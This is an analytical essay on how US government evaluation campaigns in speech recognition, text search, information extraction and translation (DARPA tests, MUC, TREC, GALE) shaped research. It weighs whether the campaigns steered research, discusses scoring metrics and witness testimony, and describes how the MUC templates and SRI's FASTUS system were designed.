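# How government-run language technology evaluations shaped what researchers built, and what this implies for AI safety testing

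## The evaluation campaigns and how they worked

Since the mid-1980s, US government agencies have organised much of the research they fund in speech recognition, text search, information extraction and machine translation around evaluation campaigns. In each round of a campaign, many research groups run their systems on the same task and data, and an organiser scores them all the same way. The groups then meet, compare methods and prepare for the next round.

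The campaigns measured research, but it is harder to tell whether they also led researchers to build things they otherwise would not have built. The question matters now because governments run safety evaluations, which test whether an AI system has dangerous abilities, behaves as intended or has working safeguards. Officials who hope these tests will influence what AI companies build are counting on an effect that the older campaigns may or may not have had.

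### The agencies and the campaigns

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Defense Department, usually paid for the campaigns and for some of the groups that entered them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, chose test material, wrote scoring software and computed or checked scores. A Navy laboratory in San Diego, the Naval Ocean Systems Center (later NRaD), began the Message Understanding Conferences, as Grishman and Sundheim recount in *Message Understanding Conference* (1996). The spy agencies had their own research office, the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA). Its *Call for 2005 Challenge Workshop Proposals* describes its mission as sponsoring "high-risk, high-payoff research" on the intelligence community's most critical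 problems.

| Years | Campaign or programme | Sponsor; organiser | What a system had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1987 | DARPA speech benchmark tests | DARPA; NIST | Write down spoken sentences |
| from 1987, sixth round in 1995 | Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) | DARPA; the Navy laboratory | Pull facts about events out of reports and enter them in a form |
| early 1990s | Air Travel Information System (ATIS) | DARPA; NIST | Answer spontaneous spoken questions about flights |
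| from 1992 | Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) | DARPA, later other defence and intelligence offices, and NIST; NIST | Find the relevant documents in a large collection |
| 2001–2008 | Advanced Question Answering for Intelligence (AQUAINT) | ARDA; NIST, through TREC | Give an analyst answers instead of a list of documents |
| 2006–2011 | Global Autonomous Language Exploitation (GALE) | DARPA; NIST | Translate and condense Arabic and Chinese speech and text |

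The six campaigns were connected. According to NIST's *A Brief History of TREC*, Charles Wayne, who started DARPA's new speech programme in 1986, also founded TREC with Donna Harman of NIST, as one of three evaluations within TIPSTER, a DARPA text-processing programme. Harman wrote in *The Text Retrieval Conferences* that MUC's success inspired TREC. AQUAINT later paid for evaluations at TREC, according to NIST's *Advanced Question Answering for Intelligence* (2014). If the same few people and laboratories account for what went well, the six successes are weaker evidence for the method than they look. The practice has also lasted. NIST's *Past Projects* lists DARPA and intelligence-community programmes that the agency evaluated as late as 2025.

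### One cycle of the common task method

The common task method organises research around a published task, shared training data, withheld test data and an agreed score that a neutral party computes. DARPA's first speech tests illustrate how the method developed, because in 1987 the organisers had only some of these elements and had to add the rest.

The cycle begins with negotiation. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987), by Pallett, who ran the tests at the National Bureau of Standards, describes more than a year of negotiation. A DARPA draft of December 1985 set out the issues. In June and July 1986 Pallett discussed marked-up portions of the draft on visits with researchers from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), MIT, Texas Instruments, Dragon Systems and BBN, a research company in Massachusetts. DARPA's contractors then debated an outline of the procedures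 at their autumn meeting. In January 1987 they and the DARPA programme manager agreed that the planned 1,200 test sentences were more than anyone needed, given how slowly the systems ran, and settled on 100. The test sentences came from a set of 2,200 queries and commands about naval ships that BBN had written. The people who took the test had therefore partly set it, which complicates any later claim that the test influenced their research, since a task that researchers help to write may describe what they already meant to build.

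The first test, in March 1987, had no agreed scoring software. Only BBN and CMU took part, and each used its own scoring program. Small differences in how their systems printed words complicated scoring. CMU's system printed "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus", and BBN's printed San Diego as two words where the reference list had one. The bureau collected the laboratories' scoring programs, combined their best features in a new one and distributed it for the October 1987 round, as Pallett (1988) explains in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA* tests.

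That program lines up the system's words with the words the speaker read, at the lowest total penalty, and counts three types of error: substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). With N words in the reference sentence, the error rate is (S + D + I) / N. Suppose a speaker reads "show all ships in Bering Strait" and the system prints "show ships in the Bering street". The system has dropped "all", added "the" and replaced "Strait". It got four of the six reference words right, or 67%, but its three errors make an error rate of 50%. Both figures are accurate, but a laboratory that works to improve one will not always improve the other.

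Organisers then release training data, the examples developers use to build and adjust their systems. Texas Instruments recorded volunteers reading BBN's sentences, and the organisers set aside about half of the recordings for training. DARPA researchers noticed that eight of the twelve test speakers for the June 1988 round also appeared in another part of the recordings, so they agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers, none of whom was in the test.

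A test score is meaningful only if the test data are kept back from the developers. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a philosophical study of machine-learning tests, set out the conditions under which a score estimates performance on new material. The first is that the test data be independent of the systems under test. DARPA's early rounds met this condition poorly, because both laboratories had the complete list of sentences and in some cases fitted their grammars, the rules for which words may follow which, to the whole list, including the test sentences. In 1988 the organisers decided to reserve a whole portion of the recordings for future rounds. MUC participants received the test messages shortly before each conference and had to run them through their systems without changing anything. At the first TREC, groups simulating a standing filter on incoming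 news had to submit their queries before NIST released the test documents, as Harman explains in *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)*.

Neutral scoring also came in gradually. In March 1987 the contractors computed their own results, and the bureau analysed them after the meeting. According to NIST's *About TREC*, TREC participants send NIST their ranked lists of documents, and NIST pools the lists, judges the documents and calculates the scores.

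Each cycle ends with a workshop where participants explain what they built and everyone can see which methods went with which scores. At MUC, only groups that had taken part in the evaluation could attend. Harman's scientific reason for meeting was that researchers had tested text search systems for some thirty years without a concerted effort to use the same data and measures, so one result rarely built on another. Participants did not always have to disclose their methods in full. The first TREC offered an evaluation-only category so that companies could enter without revealing proprietary algorithms.

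### Recall and precision

Two measures recur in the campaigns on text. Recall is the share of the correct answers that a system found. Precision is the share of the system's answers that were correct. Grishman and Sundheim give the simplest version of the formulas that MUC-2 worked out in 1989, where the answers are entries in the slots of a form:

recall = correct entries / entries in the answer key

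precision = correct entries / (correct entries + incorrect entries)

If an answer key has 20 entries and a system makes 12, of which 9 are right, its recall is 9/20, or 45%, and its precision is 9/12, or 75%. A system that makes only 4 entries, all of them right, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 20%. One that makes 40 entries and gets 14 right has a recall of 70% but a precision of 35%. Developers can usually raise one measure by accepting a lower score on the other, so a sponsor who announces how the two will count is also telling developers how cautious a system to build. In text search, recall is the share of relevant documents that the system returned, and precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant.

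### Four means of influence

A campaign could change what researchers build by several routes, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Evaluations shaped research most directly through the task definition, the written specification of what a system receives, what it must produce and what counts as correct. DARPA's first speech corpus consisted of sentences that people read aloud. ATIS used spontaneous queries, and Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991) presented them as part of a programme aimed at interactive problem solving. Laboratories working on ATIS had to handle hesitations and restarts, which they would have had little reason to do if they had worked only on read sentences. What organisers leave out of a test can matter as well. In 1987 they sent visitors to BBN and CMU to speak to the systems live, and in March the systems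 got through three to five sentences in half an hour. Pallett remarked on the considerable effort that these visits took, and the June 1988 round did without them. From then on, the test itself gave laboratories less reason to make their systems fast.

The metric, the formula that turns output into a score, can influence what developers build even when the task stays fixed. Pallett reports simulations by a researcher named Hunt of the alignment procedure in DARPA's scoring program. The procedure was nearly exact for a good system. For a very poor one with a true deletion rate of 26.9%, it gave a rate of 0.16% because it counted most of the missing words as substitutions. Hunt therefore preferred the percentage of words correct. But that percentage ignores insertions, so a developer who cared only about this score could let a system print extra words without penalty.

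Shared data and meetings work differently, by making some research cheaper and better known. In *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the IBM speech researcher, Liberman argues that the common task method "lowered barriers to entry" and created a community with shared goals. TIPSTER had four contractors on the search task, while the first TREC, which used the same collection, drew 25 participating systems by Harman's count at the time. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022), by Cieri, Liberman, Strassel and colleagues, recalls that researchers founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes recordings and texts, in 1992 because poor access to shareable data was holding the field back.

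Tying funding to scores is the most direct way to steer research. For its GALE programme, DARPA hired three teams, led by IBM, SRI International and BBN, for up to five years. It would judge them each year and could drop the worst or close the whole programme, according to the Southeast Missourian's *High-tech federal agency trying to build a better translator*. In *Language Research at DARPA*, GALE's manager, Olive (2006), charted minimum accuracy targets for each year. A go/no-go target is a score that a funded team must reach for its funding, or the programme, to continue.

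Comparing volunteers with funded teams helps to distinguish this last route from the others. AT&T entered the DARPA speech evaluations but was not among the ten groups Wayne lists as funded, so any effect the tests had on its research did not come from a threat to a DARPA grant. Later programmes made the same comparison possible on a larger scale. For instance, NIST ran a public counterpart to a DARPA programme on languages with little available data, so that outsiders could take the evaluation alongside the funded teams.

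### Steering and its rivals

Steering here means a change in what researchers build that would not have happened, or would have happened at a different time, without the campaign. A campaign that brought a capability forward by five years therefore steered research, even if someone would have built it eventually. Steering is a causal claim that depends on what would have happened without the campaign, which nobody observed. Rising scores do not establish it, because systems may have been improving anyway. High participation does not establish it either, because participants may have brought work they had already done.

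Grishman and Sundheim write that the MUC evaluations "in large part have shaped the research program in information extraction". In a footnote to that sentence, they list extraction projects that were under way before the first MUC, including work on medical narratives at New York University and on equipment-failure reports at the Naval Research Laboratory. The two statements are compatible, because a campaign can enlarge and redirect work it did not begin. But these earlier projects also suggest the most serious rival explanation, which is that sponsors picked work that was already growing.

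Speech recognition is a strong case for that explanation. Fred Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, and his group there was comparing algorithms on fixed training and test sets, with automatic scores, well before DARPA's programme of 1986. Liberman writes that DARPA's effort grew partly out of Jelinek's attempts to share the cost of data, and that Wayne adopted the idea of quantitative comparison (at first, it seems, mainly to reassure sceptics). In text search, the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s were a forerunner, and other researchers used their test collection for decades. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace many of the method's principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 work on handwritten characters, but they argue that DARPA had the authority and resources to make the method a norm, and that doing so fostered the move from hand-written rules to machine learning. On that view, DARPA's contribution was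 to spread the method. This could still count as steering if laboratories would not have adopted it on their own.

A sponsor's selection rules can produce the same appearance. A key criterion for ARDA's workshops was a credible plan for moving results into intelligence work. Projects with such a plan were probably already closer to success, although ARDA also asked for novel approaches and unusual contractors.

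More data and faster computers are another rival explanation for the progress. The AAAI, the main American society for AI research, credits DARPA's quantitative objectives, steady multiyear funding and common task method in its summary of a 2020 article by Liberman and Wayne. It says that the research teams also took advantage of growing data sets and rapidly increasing computing power. Computing power grew for reasons unrelated to language research, but the campaigns produced some of the data. Where a sponsor paid for the recordings that made a method work, the growth of data was partly an effect of the campaign and should not count wholly against the campaign's influence.

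Commercial demand could also explain much of what researchers built. Companies wanted dictation, search and translation whether or not an agency held a test. NIST states that most commercial search engines include technology first developed in TREC. That may be right, but search companies had good reason to look for better ranking methods by themselves. DARPA funded speech and language research for decades, and the same money without any scores might have kept the same people on the same problems. Researchers may also have changed their descriptions more than their systems, presenting existing work in the terms of the sponsor's task.

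### What each kind of evidence can show

Participants' recollections can reveal motives and decisions that nobody wrote down at the time, but participants often have a stake in the campaign's reputation. Design records show who proposed a task, when, and why, but they cannot show that anyone built something different as a result. Publication records can show when researchers moved into or out of a topic, though something else may have caused both the moves and the campaign.

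Surveys can quantify a campaign's benefits if respondents can judge what they would have done without it. Score histories show improvement on a fixed task but not its cause. Tests of a metric show whether higher scores meant better systems. Tracing one capability from its beginnings gives the order of events, which can rule out some explanations. For example, a campaign cannot have started a capability that was already well developed before it. Comparison cases, where a capability grew without a campaign or a campaign failed to produce one, come closest to showing what would have happened without the testing. But there are few of them, and they differ from one another in many ways besides the testing.

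## What the people who ran and entered the evaluations remember

Most accounts of how DARPA's tests changed speech and language research trace back to a few people who took part. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, has worked in DARPA language programmes since the mid-1980s. Kenneth Church, a computational linguist, helped bring statistical methods back into the field at about the same time. In their telling, John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories executive, talked American sponsors out of funding language technology in the 1960s. DARPA tried speech research again in the 1970s and failed, and in the mid-1980s Charles Wayne regained the funding by promising neutral scores. This outline is roughly right, but several details conflict with documents from the time in ways that affect how much credit the tests deserve.

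### Pierce's two interventions

Pierce had supervised the team that developed the transistor, and sponsors listened to him. He chaired ALPAC, the National Academy of Sciences committee that reported on machine translation in 1966. According to Liberman, the report persuaded the US government to stop paying for translation research. The committee recommended basic research in computational linguistics instead, which it compared to particle physics but thought would cost much less.

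Three years later Pierce criticised speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," he wrote. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, so the work was "an experience, not an experiment". *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises his scientific argument. People hear rather little of what others say to them and fill in the rest from memory, so on a noisy train a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce inferred that no machine could take down general speech without something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Shared tests could not give machines that knowledge, but researchers could use them to answer the charge that nobody learned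 anything from building these systems.

It is less clear how much research Pierce stopped. Liberman writes that the two interventions halted most American work in both fields. For about a decade after 1972, he says, most US laboratories other than IBM either stayed out of speech recognition or worked on very limited problems, such as a small vocabulary spoken one word at a time by a speaker the system had been trained on. Bell Laboratories stopped its research, but Furui recalls that Itakura, a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it after a few years. Pierce may have deterred other sponsors, but DARPA began a large programme in 1971, only two years after his letter, on a much harder problem than the ones Liberman lists.

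### DARPA's programme of 1971–76

Liberman has described this programme as a failure that DARPA cut off after three years, but dates from other sources contradict the three-year figure. Reddy recounts in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that a group of scientists recommended a five-year effort in 1971, and that his group at Carnegie Mellon first demonstrated its Harpy system in September 1976. BBN was still reporting progress on its speech understanding system for November 1975 to January 1976.

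Harpy surpassed the numerical targets the 1971 group had set, so the results were also better than the word "failure" suggests. The targets called for a system that accepted connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a constrained task. It had to get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10% of cases, using about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. Harpy handled 1,011 words, got the meaning wrong 5% of the time and the words wrong 3% of the time, and ran about ten times faster than required. Reddy calls the programme one of the few cases in AI research of a five-year prediction that came true on time and within budget. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) agrees that Harpy surpassed the goals.

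Still, the targets were loose. Alspector and Dietterich point out that the training and test recordings came from the same five speakers and that Harpy could accept only a narrow range of sentences. Reddy's figures for his group's other system, Hearsay-II, give some idea of how much the narrow range helped. On about 100 utterances from its own training data, Hearsay-II had a semantic error rate of 16% with the simple grammar that Harpy used and 26% with a more complex one. Reddy nevertheless writes that Hearsay-II "achieves similar accuracy" to Harpy. Carnegie Mellon was also reporting on its own work, and Reddy's account mentions no neutral party that computed the scores. Probably the fairest conclusion is that one team met the targets as written, but that doing so showed little about whether anyone could use the result.

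The field lost its funding even though a research team had met an ambitious numerical target, so meeting a target was not enough to keep a sponsor interested. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, blames Pierce's criticisms for the "funding winter" that lasted until the mid-1980s, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because DARPA funded a five-year programme after he made them.

### Wayne's case for starting again

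Church claims that without Wayne's emphasis on evaluation, no American sponsor in the mid-1980s would have paid for a speech and language programme. According to Liberman, prospective users in the Defense Department objected that no amount of measurement would turn water into gasoline, an image from Pierce's letter, while researchers disliked the prospect of constant testing. Wayne responded with a programme that Church calls "glamour-and-deceit-proof". DARPA's neutral scorer checked the scores, so a contractor could not explain away a poor one.

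Church also remembers that during the AI boom, before there were such scores, researchers would end each round of funding by declaring its problems solved and then propose something more ambitious. In 1988, when he was preparing a paper on a program that labels each word in a text with its part of speech, people told him that this problem was solved, along with all of syntax, and that he should work on something harder. He presented the program anyway, and to his surprise the audience was pleased to see something that worked. If his memory is fair, sponsors were influencing research long before they published any scores, by paying for ambition without checking the results, and the tests replaced those incentives with different ones.

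The story that one manager, Wayne, brought back both the money and the testing is probably too simple. People at DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards were already thinking about performance tests in 1985. The March 1987 test was based on a DARPA draft from December 1985, and Pallett also drew on a model for assessing speech recognisers that he had published a few months before that draft. Liberman says Wayne started the new speech programme in 1986, while AAAI gives 1988 as the start of his first term as a DARPA programme manager. Wayne may well have worked on the programme before he held the title.

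### From ship queries to telephone calls

Word error rate, the measure that made the speech tests famous, was computed by the Bureau's 1987 scoring program from substitutions, deletions and insertions. It treats every word as equally important. Suppose a speaker reads the nine-word sentence "the chairman said profits did not fall last year". One system prints "the chairman said profits did fall last year", which has one deletion and a word error rate of 1/9, or 11%. Another prints "a chairman says profit did not fall last year", which has three substitutions and a word error rate of 33%. The first system gets the better score even though it reversed the meaning. DARPA's 1971 targets had counted errors of meaning, which are closer to what a user cares about, but software cannot count them by lining up two strings of words.

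The series began with Resource Management, the queries and commands about naval ships from the 1987 tests, which speakers read aloud from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Laboratories ran the March 1987 material twice, once with a grammar that limited which words could come next and once with nearly all 1,000 words possible at every point. By the early 1990s DARPA's researchers wanted a bigger problem. *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation*, by Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues, describes the replacement, a test of continuous speech recognition (CSR) in which people read *Wall Street Journal* articles aloud. The main test in November 1993 used texts drawn from the newspaper's 64,000 most frequent words. A second version, with a 5,000-word vocabulary, was for laboratories that were not ready for the full one. Organisers also turned to Switchboard, a collection of recorded, unscripted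 telephone conversations.

By the mid-1990s the best systems got roughly 4% of words wrong on Resource Management when they used its grammar, about 7% on business news and more than 40% on Switchboard. Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* reported that in the early 2000s NIST was still measuring error rates of 25–30% on conversational telephone speech. DARPA had just started its EARS programme to cut that by a factor of five in five years, to around 5% or 6%. Well over a decade later, companies were reporting Switchboard error rates within the range by which human transcribers disagree with one another.

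These error rates measure progress only within a task. Comparing Harpy's 3% in 1976 with the 25–30% of 25 years later would wrongly suggest that speech recognition had got worse. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a slide that reproduces a NIST chart starting in 1988, therefore separates read, spontaneous, conversational and broadcast speech.

Kubala and colleagues, who formed the committee that designed the 1993 tests, say that researchers were already working on adapting systems to new speakers, dialects, microphones and noise, but could not test any of this with Resource Management. The committee therefore defined tests to "exercise the primary interests of all participants". Its members came from BBN, IBM, AT&T, Carnegie Mellon, Dragon Systems, SRI and half a dozen other organisations. On this evidence, the laboratories influenced the tests at least as much as the tests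 influenced the laboratories. Large-vocabulary dictation, the central problem in the 1993 evaluation, had been IBM's goal since the 1970s.

The same committee does claim that competition on the older task, Resource Management, quickly spread new techniques through speech laboratories around the world. This claim concerns how fast methods spread between groups, and it could be true even if the groups had chosen the problems themselves.

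### Liberman's causal claims

Liberman goes further than the committee, and his argument has several parts that need separate evidence.

Liberman first argues, in his obituary of Fred Jelinek, that scores justified stable funding for decades by proving gradual progress, even though no commercially decisive application had appeared. The history of Harpy gives this some support. Harpy's builders could show that they had met a target on a deadline, whereas Wayne's programme could show a sponsor error rates that fell every year on the same task. But this compares only two programmes, a decade apart, and DARPA's budget and interest in AI had changed in the meantime. And if Liberman is right, scores affected how much research was done, which does not mean they changed its direction.

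He adds that automatic scoring changed how researchers worked day to day, and that those who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, keeping any change that improved the score. This is plausible because any laboratory with the data could score its own system once the Bureau distributed its scoring program in 1987. But hourly testing must have come later, with faster computers or programs, because 100 sentences would have taken between 10 and 17 hours at the pace of that spring's live tests. Hourly testing depended on both automatic scoring and computing power, so it makes little sense to treat them as rival explanations here.

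Liberman also says that taking part became so valuable that groups joined without DARPA's money. Eleven research groups entered the tests of November 1993, and AT&T, which DARPA had not been funding, had a seat on the committee that designed them. One attraction was that the organisers supplied about 62 hours of training speech and a ready-made model of which words tend to follow which. In one required part of the main test, every group had to use that word model and no more than that amount of speech, so a laboratory could find out whether its treatment of sound was better than its rivals' or whether it merely had more data. That gave unfunded groups a good reason to enter, but it is weaker evidence that they changed what they built, since AT&T helped design the tests it entered.

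Liberman argues that scored evaluations favoured statistical methods, which always have a best guess. Language is ambiguous, and a linguist with a rule-based system may be content to list every permissible reading of a sentence or to reject a sentence that fits no rule, but a scored system has to give one answer. The rules of the 1987 test support his argument. Pallett specified that the percentage of correct sentences would be calculated over all the sentences in the test, including any that a system rejected because they did not parse, and that only a system's top-ranked answer would count for the required scores.

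An invented example shows how the scoring rule can change the winner. A rule-based system accepts 70 of 100 sentences, gets 60 of them entirely right, and declines the other 30. A statistical system tries all 100 and gets 67 right, including 12 of the 30 that the rule-based system declined. Under Pallett's rule, which counts all 100 sentences, the statistical system wins by 67% to 60%. If the rule had counted only the sentences each system attempted, the rule-based system would have won by 86% to 67%. The scoring could therefore favor statistical systems even if nobody at the Bureau had an opinion about statistical methods.

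Statistical speech recognition was older than the tests, both at IBM and at Carnegie Mellon, where James Baker demonstrated a system called Dragon in April 1974. Dragon treated speech as a chain of states, with a probability for each transition between them. Harpy was the system that met DARPA's targets in 1976. Alspector and Dietterich describe it as a probabilistic model in Dragon's line, but Reddy, who helped to build it, says that it kept Dragon's network and dropped the transition probabilities. With five speakers and a tightly restricted grammar, Harpy apparently didn't need them. A published target therefore does not in itself favour statistical methods. They seem to gain an advantage when the task is too broad for hand-written restrictions to remove most of the ambiguity, and the people who write the task definition decide how broad it is.

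Liberman also counted how many computational linguistics papers used published data and a published metric. None of 34 papers from 1983 did, while nearly all of 274 from 2010 did. Some of this change surely began in the speech programme, whose researchers and habits moved into work on text, but two samples 27 years apart don't show when it happened. Church recalls that a paper with an evaluation section was unusual in the early 1990s and a paper without one was unusual ten years later. That puts the change after DARPA's tests began, but it also coincides with a large increase in available data, which Church gives as a reason for the revival of statistical work. Research on text search had used shared tests since the 1960s without any push from DARPA. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces many capabilities of speech recognition systems to early work by statisticians,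 electrical engineers and information theorists, and describes government and industry funding as complementary. Liberman's count also covers only how researchers backed up their claims, and they could have adopted published metrics wholesale while still building much the same systems.

### How far to trust the witnesses

Several people tell this story in similar terms, but their accounts are not independent. Liberman wrote his 2020 history of DARPA's language programmes with Wayne, and a 2021 retrospective on the field, *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, with Church. When Church explains why Wayne's idea worked, he mostly passes on Liberman's reasons. Liberman also helped found the Linguistic Data Consortium, which depends on demand for shared data. None of this makes their account false, but their agreement is weaker evidence for it than agreement among three unconnected people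 would be.

The slips in Liberman's version also all make the restart look more decisive. He shortens the 1970s programme, calls it a failure and understates how much happened in the years before 1986. Hindsight usually distorts success stories this way, and I would not assume he did it on purpose.

Other parts of the testimony deserve more weight because they go against the witnesses' own interests. Liberman concedes that DARPA at first wanted mainly to reassure sceptics. If so, nobody planned most of the benefits he describes. Church has become one of the sharpest critics of the statistical revival, although he owes much of his career to it.

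### The dissenters

The best-known complaint about the tests is that they were "like being in first grade again", with someone telling researchers exactly what to do and then testing them over and over. Liberman attributes it to Richard Schwartz of BBN. The Jelinek obituary attributes it to "many researchers" and has kindergarten instead of first grade, so the exact words may not be reliable. A December 1974 report on BBN's speech project by Woods, Bates and colleagues lists Schwartz as an author, so he had worked for DARPA before the regular tests existed and could compare the two periods. His complaint is also some of the better evidence that the tests changed what researchers did, since people rarely resent being told to do what they already planned to do.

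Church objects to what happened after the method had won. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), he wrote that he and his allies had wanted only a little space for statistical work, but succeeded so thoroughly that there was "no longer much room for anything else". He has since complained that the research literature is turning into a giant leaderboard, a list of systems ranked by score, where a paper needs a better score but hardly needs to explain the improvement. If he is right, the tests also discouraged some research, which is hard to find in any record because it was never done.

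A leaderboard can also mislead people. It rarely shows margins of error. One part of the March 1987 test contained 836 words, and if errors fall independently, a system with a true error rate of 5% could easily have scored anywhere from 3.5% to 6.5% on it by chance. Two laboratories a percentage point apart might have ranked in the opposite order on a different test of the same size. And when the answer key allows only one answer to a question that has several good ones, the other good answers count as mistakes.

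Church's most serious worry is how systems perform outside the test. Jack Godfrey, who helped to create Switchboard, noticed a large gap between systems' performance in standard evaluations and their performance on sponsors' actual problems. Church attributes much of this gap to drawing training and test material from the same source, which never happens in real use. The organisers of the 1993 speech tests had seen this danger. One of the nine optional tests that Kubala and colleagues describe used articles from the *San Jose Mercury* and barred laboratories from training on that newspaper, but no laboratory entered it.

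## Design records: how the Message Understanding Conferences defined information extraction

The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) are better documented than the speech tests. Participants in the speech tests have described DARPA's influence mostly from memory, while the MUC organisers and competing laboratories explained their decisions in papers written at the time. The teams had no common task in 1987, but by 1993 they had one that took more than 40 pages to specify, and the organisers had begun to worry about the task's effect on the research.

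### From no set format to 47 slots

The first conference had six teams, 12 paragraphs taken from naval messages, and no defined task or metric, according to Xu (2024) in *Biography of Ralph Grishman and some early history of Information Extraction*. Each team designed its own format for recording what a message said, so nobody could compare the results.

By 1989 the organisers had settled on a form called a template. They described a class of events, and for each such event in a text, a system had to fill slots for the event's type, agent, time, place and so on. *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, by Grishman and Sundheim, records how the template grew.

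| Round | Texts | What a system had to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| MUC-1, 1987 | Naval messages | Each team's own format |
| MUC-2, 1989 | Naval messages about sightings and engagements | 10 slots |
| MUC-3, 1991 | News reports about terrorism in Latin America | 18 slots |
| MUC-4, 1992 | The same kind of reports | 24 slots |
| MUC-5, 1993 | News of joint ventures and of circuit manufacture, in English and Japanese | 47 slots in 11 linked forms, for joint ventures |

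In one example from MUC-3, a Colombian television channel reported on 3 April 1990 that three heavily armed men had kidnapped a Liberal senator, Federico Estrada Velez, in Medellín, and that a group called the Extraditables had claimed responsibility by telephone. The correct template gives the date, "kidnapping" as the type of incident and "terrorist act" as its category. It lists the three men as the individual perpetrators and the Extraditables as the organisation, whose guilt is marked "claimed or admitted". The senator is recorded as the only human target and as a government official, and the location is the city of Medellín, Colombia. Five slots, such as those for damaged buildings or vehicles, do not apply, and two more are blank because the report did not include the information.

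The report also said that the senator had no bodyguards, that the men forced him into a blue Renault at a traffic light, and that a week earlier he had rejected talks between the government and drug traffickers. Most readers would guess that the last fact was related to the kidnapping. But the template had no slot for a motive, so a team gained nothing by building a system that could find one.

The sponsors' interests decided much of what got a slot. Sundheim explains in *Overview of the Third Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference* that the rules reflected the needs of an analyst who follows terrorism in the news. The organisers collected articles with a keyword search, and about half of those in the test were irrelevant. Some used a keyword only figuratively, as in "social explosion", and others described ordinary crime or guerrilla warfare. Systems had to extract nothing from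 these articles.

Participants also helped define the task. The planning committee for MUC-3 came mainly from teams that had entered the previous round, and each team spent at least two person-weeks filling in templates by hand for the training texts. DARPA funded about two-thirds of the entrants, sometimes only for travel and never for more than about half the cost, which teams typically estimated at one person-year of work.

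### Scoring a template

At MUC-3, a slot that matched the answer key earned one point and a partly correct slot earned half a point. The scorers used these points instead of a count of correct entries to calculate recall and precision. Any entry that should not have been there lowered precision.

Suppose a system reads the kidnapping report. The key has ten entries, not counting the template's serial number. The system gets six of them right, earns half a point for writing only "Colombia" as the location, and misses the other three. It also wrongly enters the blue Renault as a physical target. It has earned 6.5 points and made eight entries, so its recall is 6.5/10, or 65%, and its precision is 6.5/8, or 81%.

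Two numbers do not give a ranking. At MUC-3 the organisers asked each team to submit a run in which recall and precision were as high and as similar as possible. At MUC-4 they added a combined measure, the F-measure, which Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, in *FASTUS*, define as

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

where P is precision, R is recall and β sets their relative importance. With β = 1 the formula reduces to 2PR / (P + R). The best overall result at MUC-5 was 57% recall and 64% precision, so

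F = (2 × 0.64 × 0.57) / (0.64 + 0.57) = 0.7296 / 1.21 ≈ 0.60

For the same system F falls to 0.58 when β is 2 and rises to 0.62 when β is 0.5. Values of β above 1 therefore give more weight to recall, which was this system's weaker side. (Hobbs and colleagues describe the effect of β the wrong way round, although their formula is correct.)

An ordinary average would overrate a very cautious system. One with 100% precision and 20% recall would average 60%, but its F is only 0.33. When β is 1, a small gain in the lower of the two measures raises F more than an equal gain in the higher one. At 44% recall and 55% precision, an extra point of recall raises F about one and a half times as much as an extra point of precision. Every system at MUC-3 had higher precision than recall, so a team that wanted a better F usually had to make its system find more, even if it also made some additional mistakes.

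### Why SRI replaced its system

SRI International, a research institute in California, entered a system called TACITUS in MUC-2 and MUC-3. TACITUS parsed each sentence in full, working out the grammatical role of every part, and then reasoned about which assumptions would best explain the text. It had the highest precision of any system at MUC-3, but its recall was mediocre and it took 36 hours to process 100 messages.

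For MUC-4 the same group built FASTUS, which took about 12 minutes. *SRI International*, a 1992 description of the system by Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, gives three reasons for the change from TACITUS. The group had noticed how well the University of Massachusetts had done at MUC-3 with a fairly simple system, and they were impressed by the speed of a colleague's work on simplified grammars. They also found it "simply too embarassing" to report TACITUS's running time at the conference. Two of these reasons came directly from taking part in the evaluation.

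FASTUS is a chain of finite-state machines. Each machine reads its input one item at a time and has a fixed number of states, so it cannot follow clauses nested to any depth, as English grammar allows. Linguists had long known about this limit, and Hobbs and colleagues think it had discouraged researchers from trying such machines on hard problems.

The system worked in four steps:

1. It searched each sentence for one of 253 trigger words, such as "hostage", and normally ignored sentences without one.
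2. It grouped the words into short phrases, such as "the newly elected president", without working out how the phrases fitted together into a sentence.
3. It compared the sequence of phrases with 95 patterns written for the task. One of them matches a perpetrator who attacked somebody's property in some place, on some date, with some device.
4. It merged incidents that seemed to be the same one and converted the result into a template.

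An article dated 19 April 1989 contained the sentence "Guerrillas attacked Merino's home in San Salvador 5 days ago with explosives." FASTUS recorded an attack on 14 April, with guerrillas as the perpetrators and Merino's home as the target, but missed the explosives because of a bug. It also made an error that a human reader would not, merging this attack with another in the same article and recording Merino, the vice president-elect, as the attorney general's driver.

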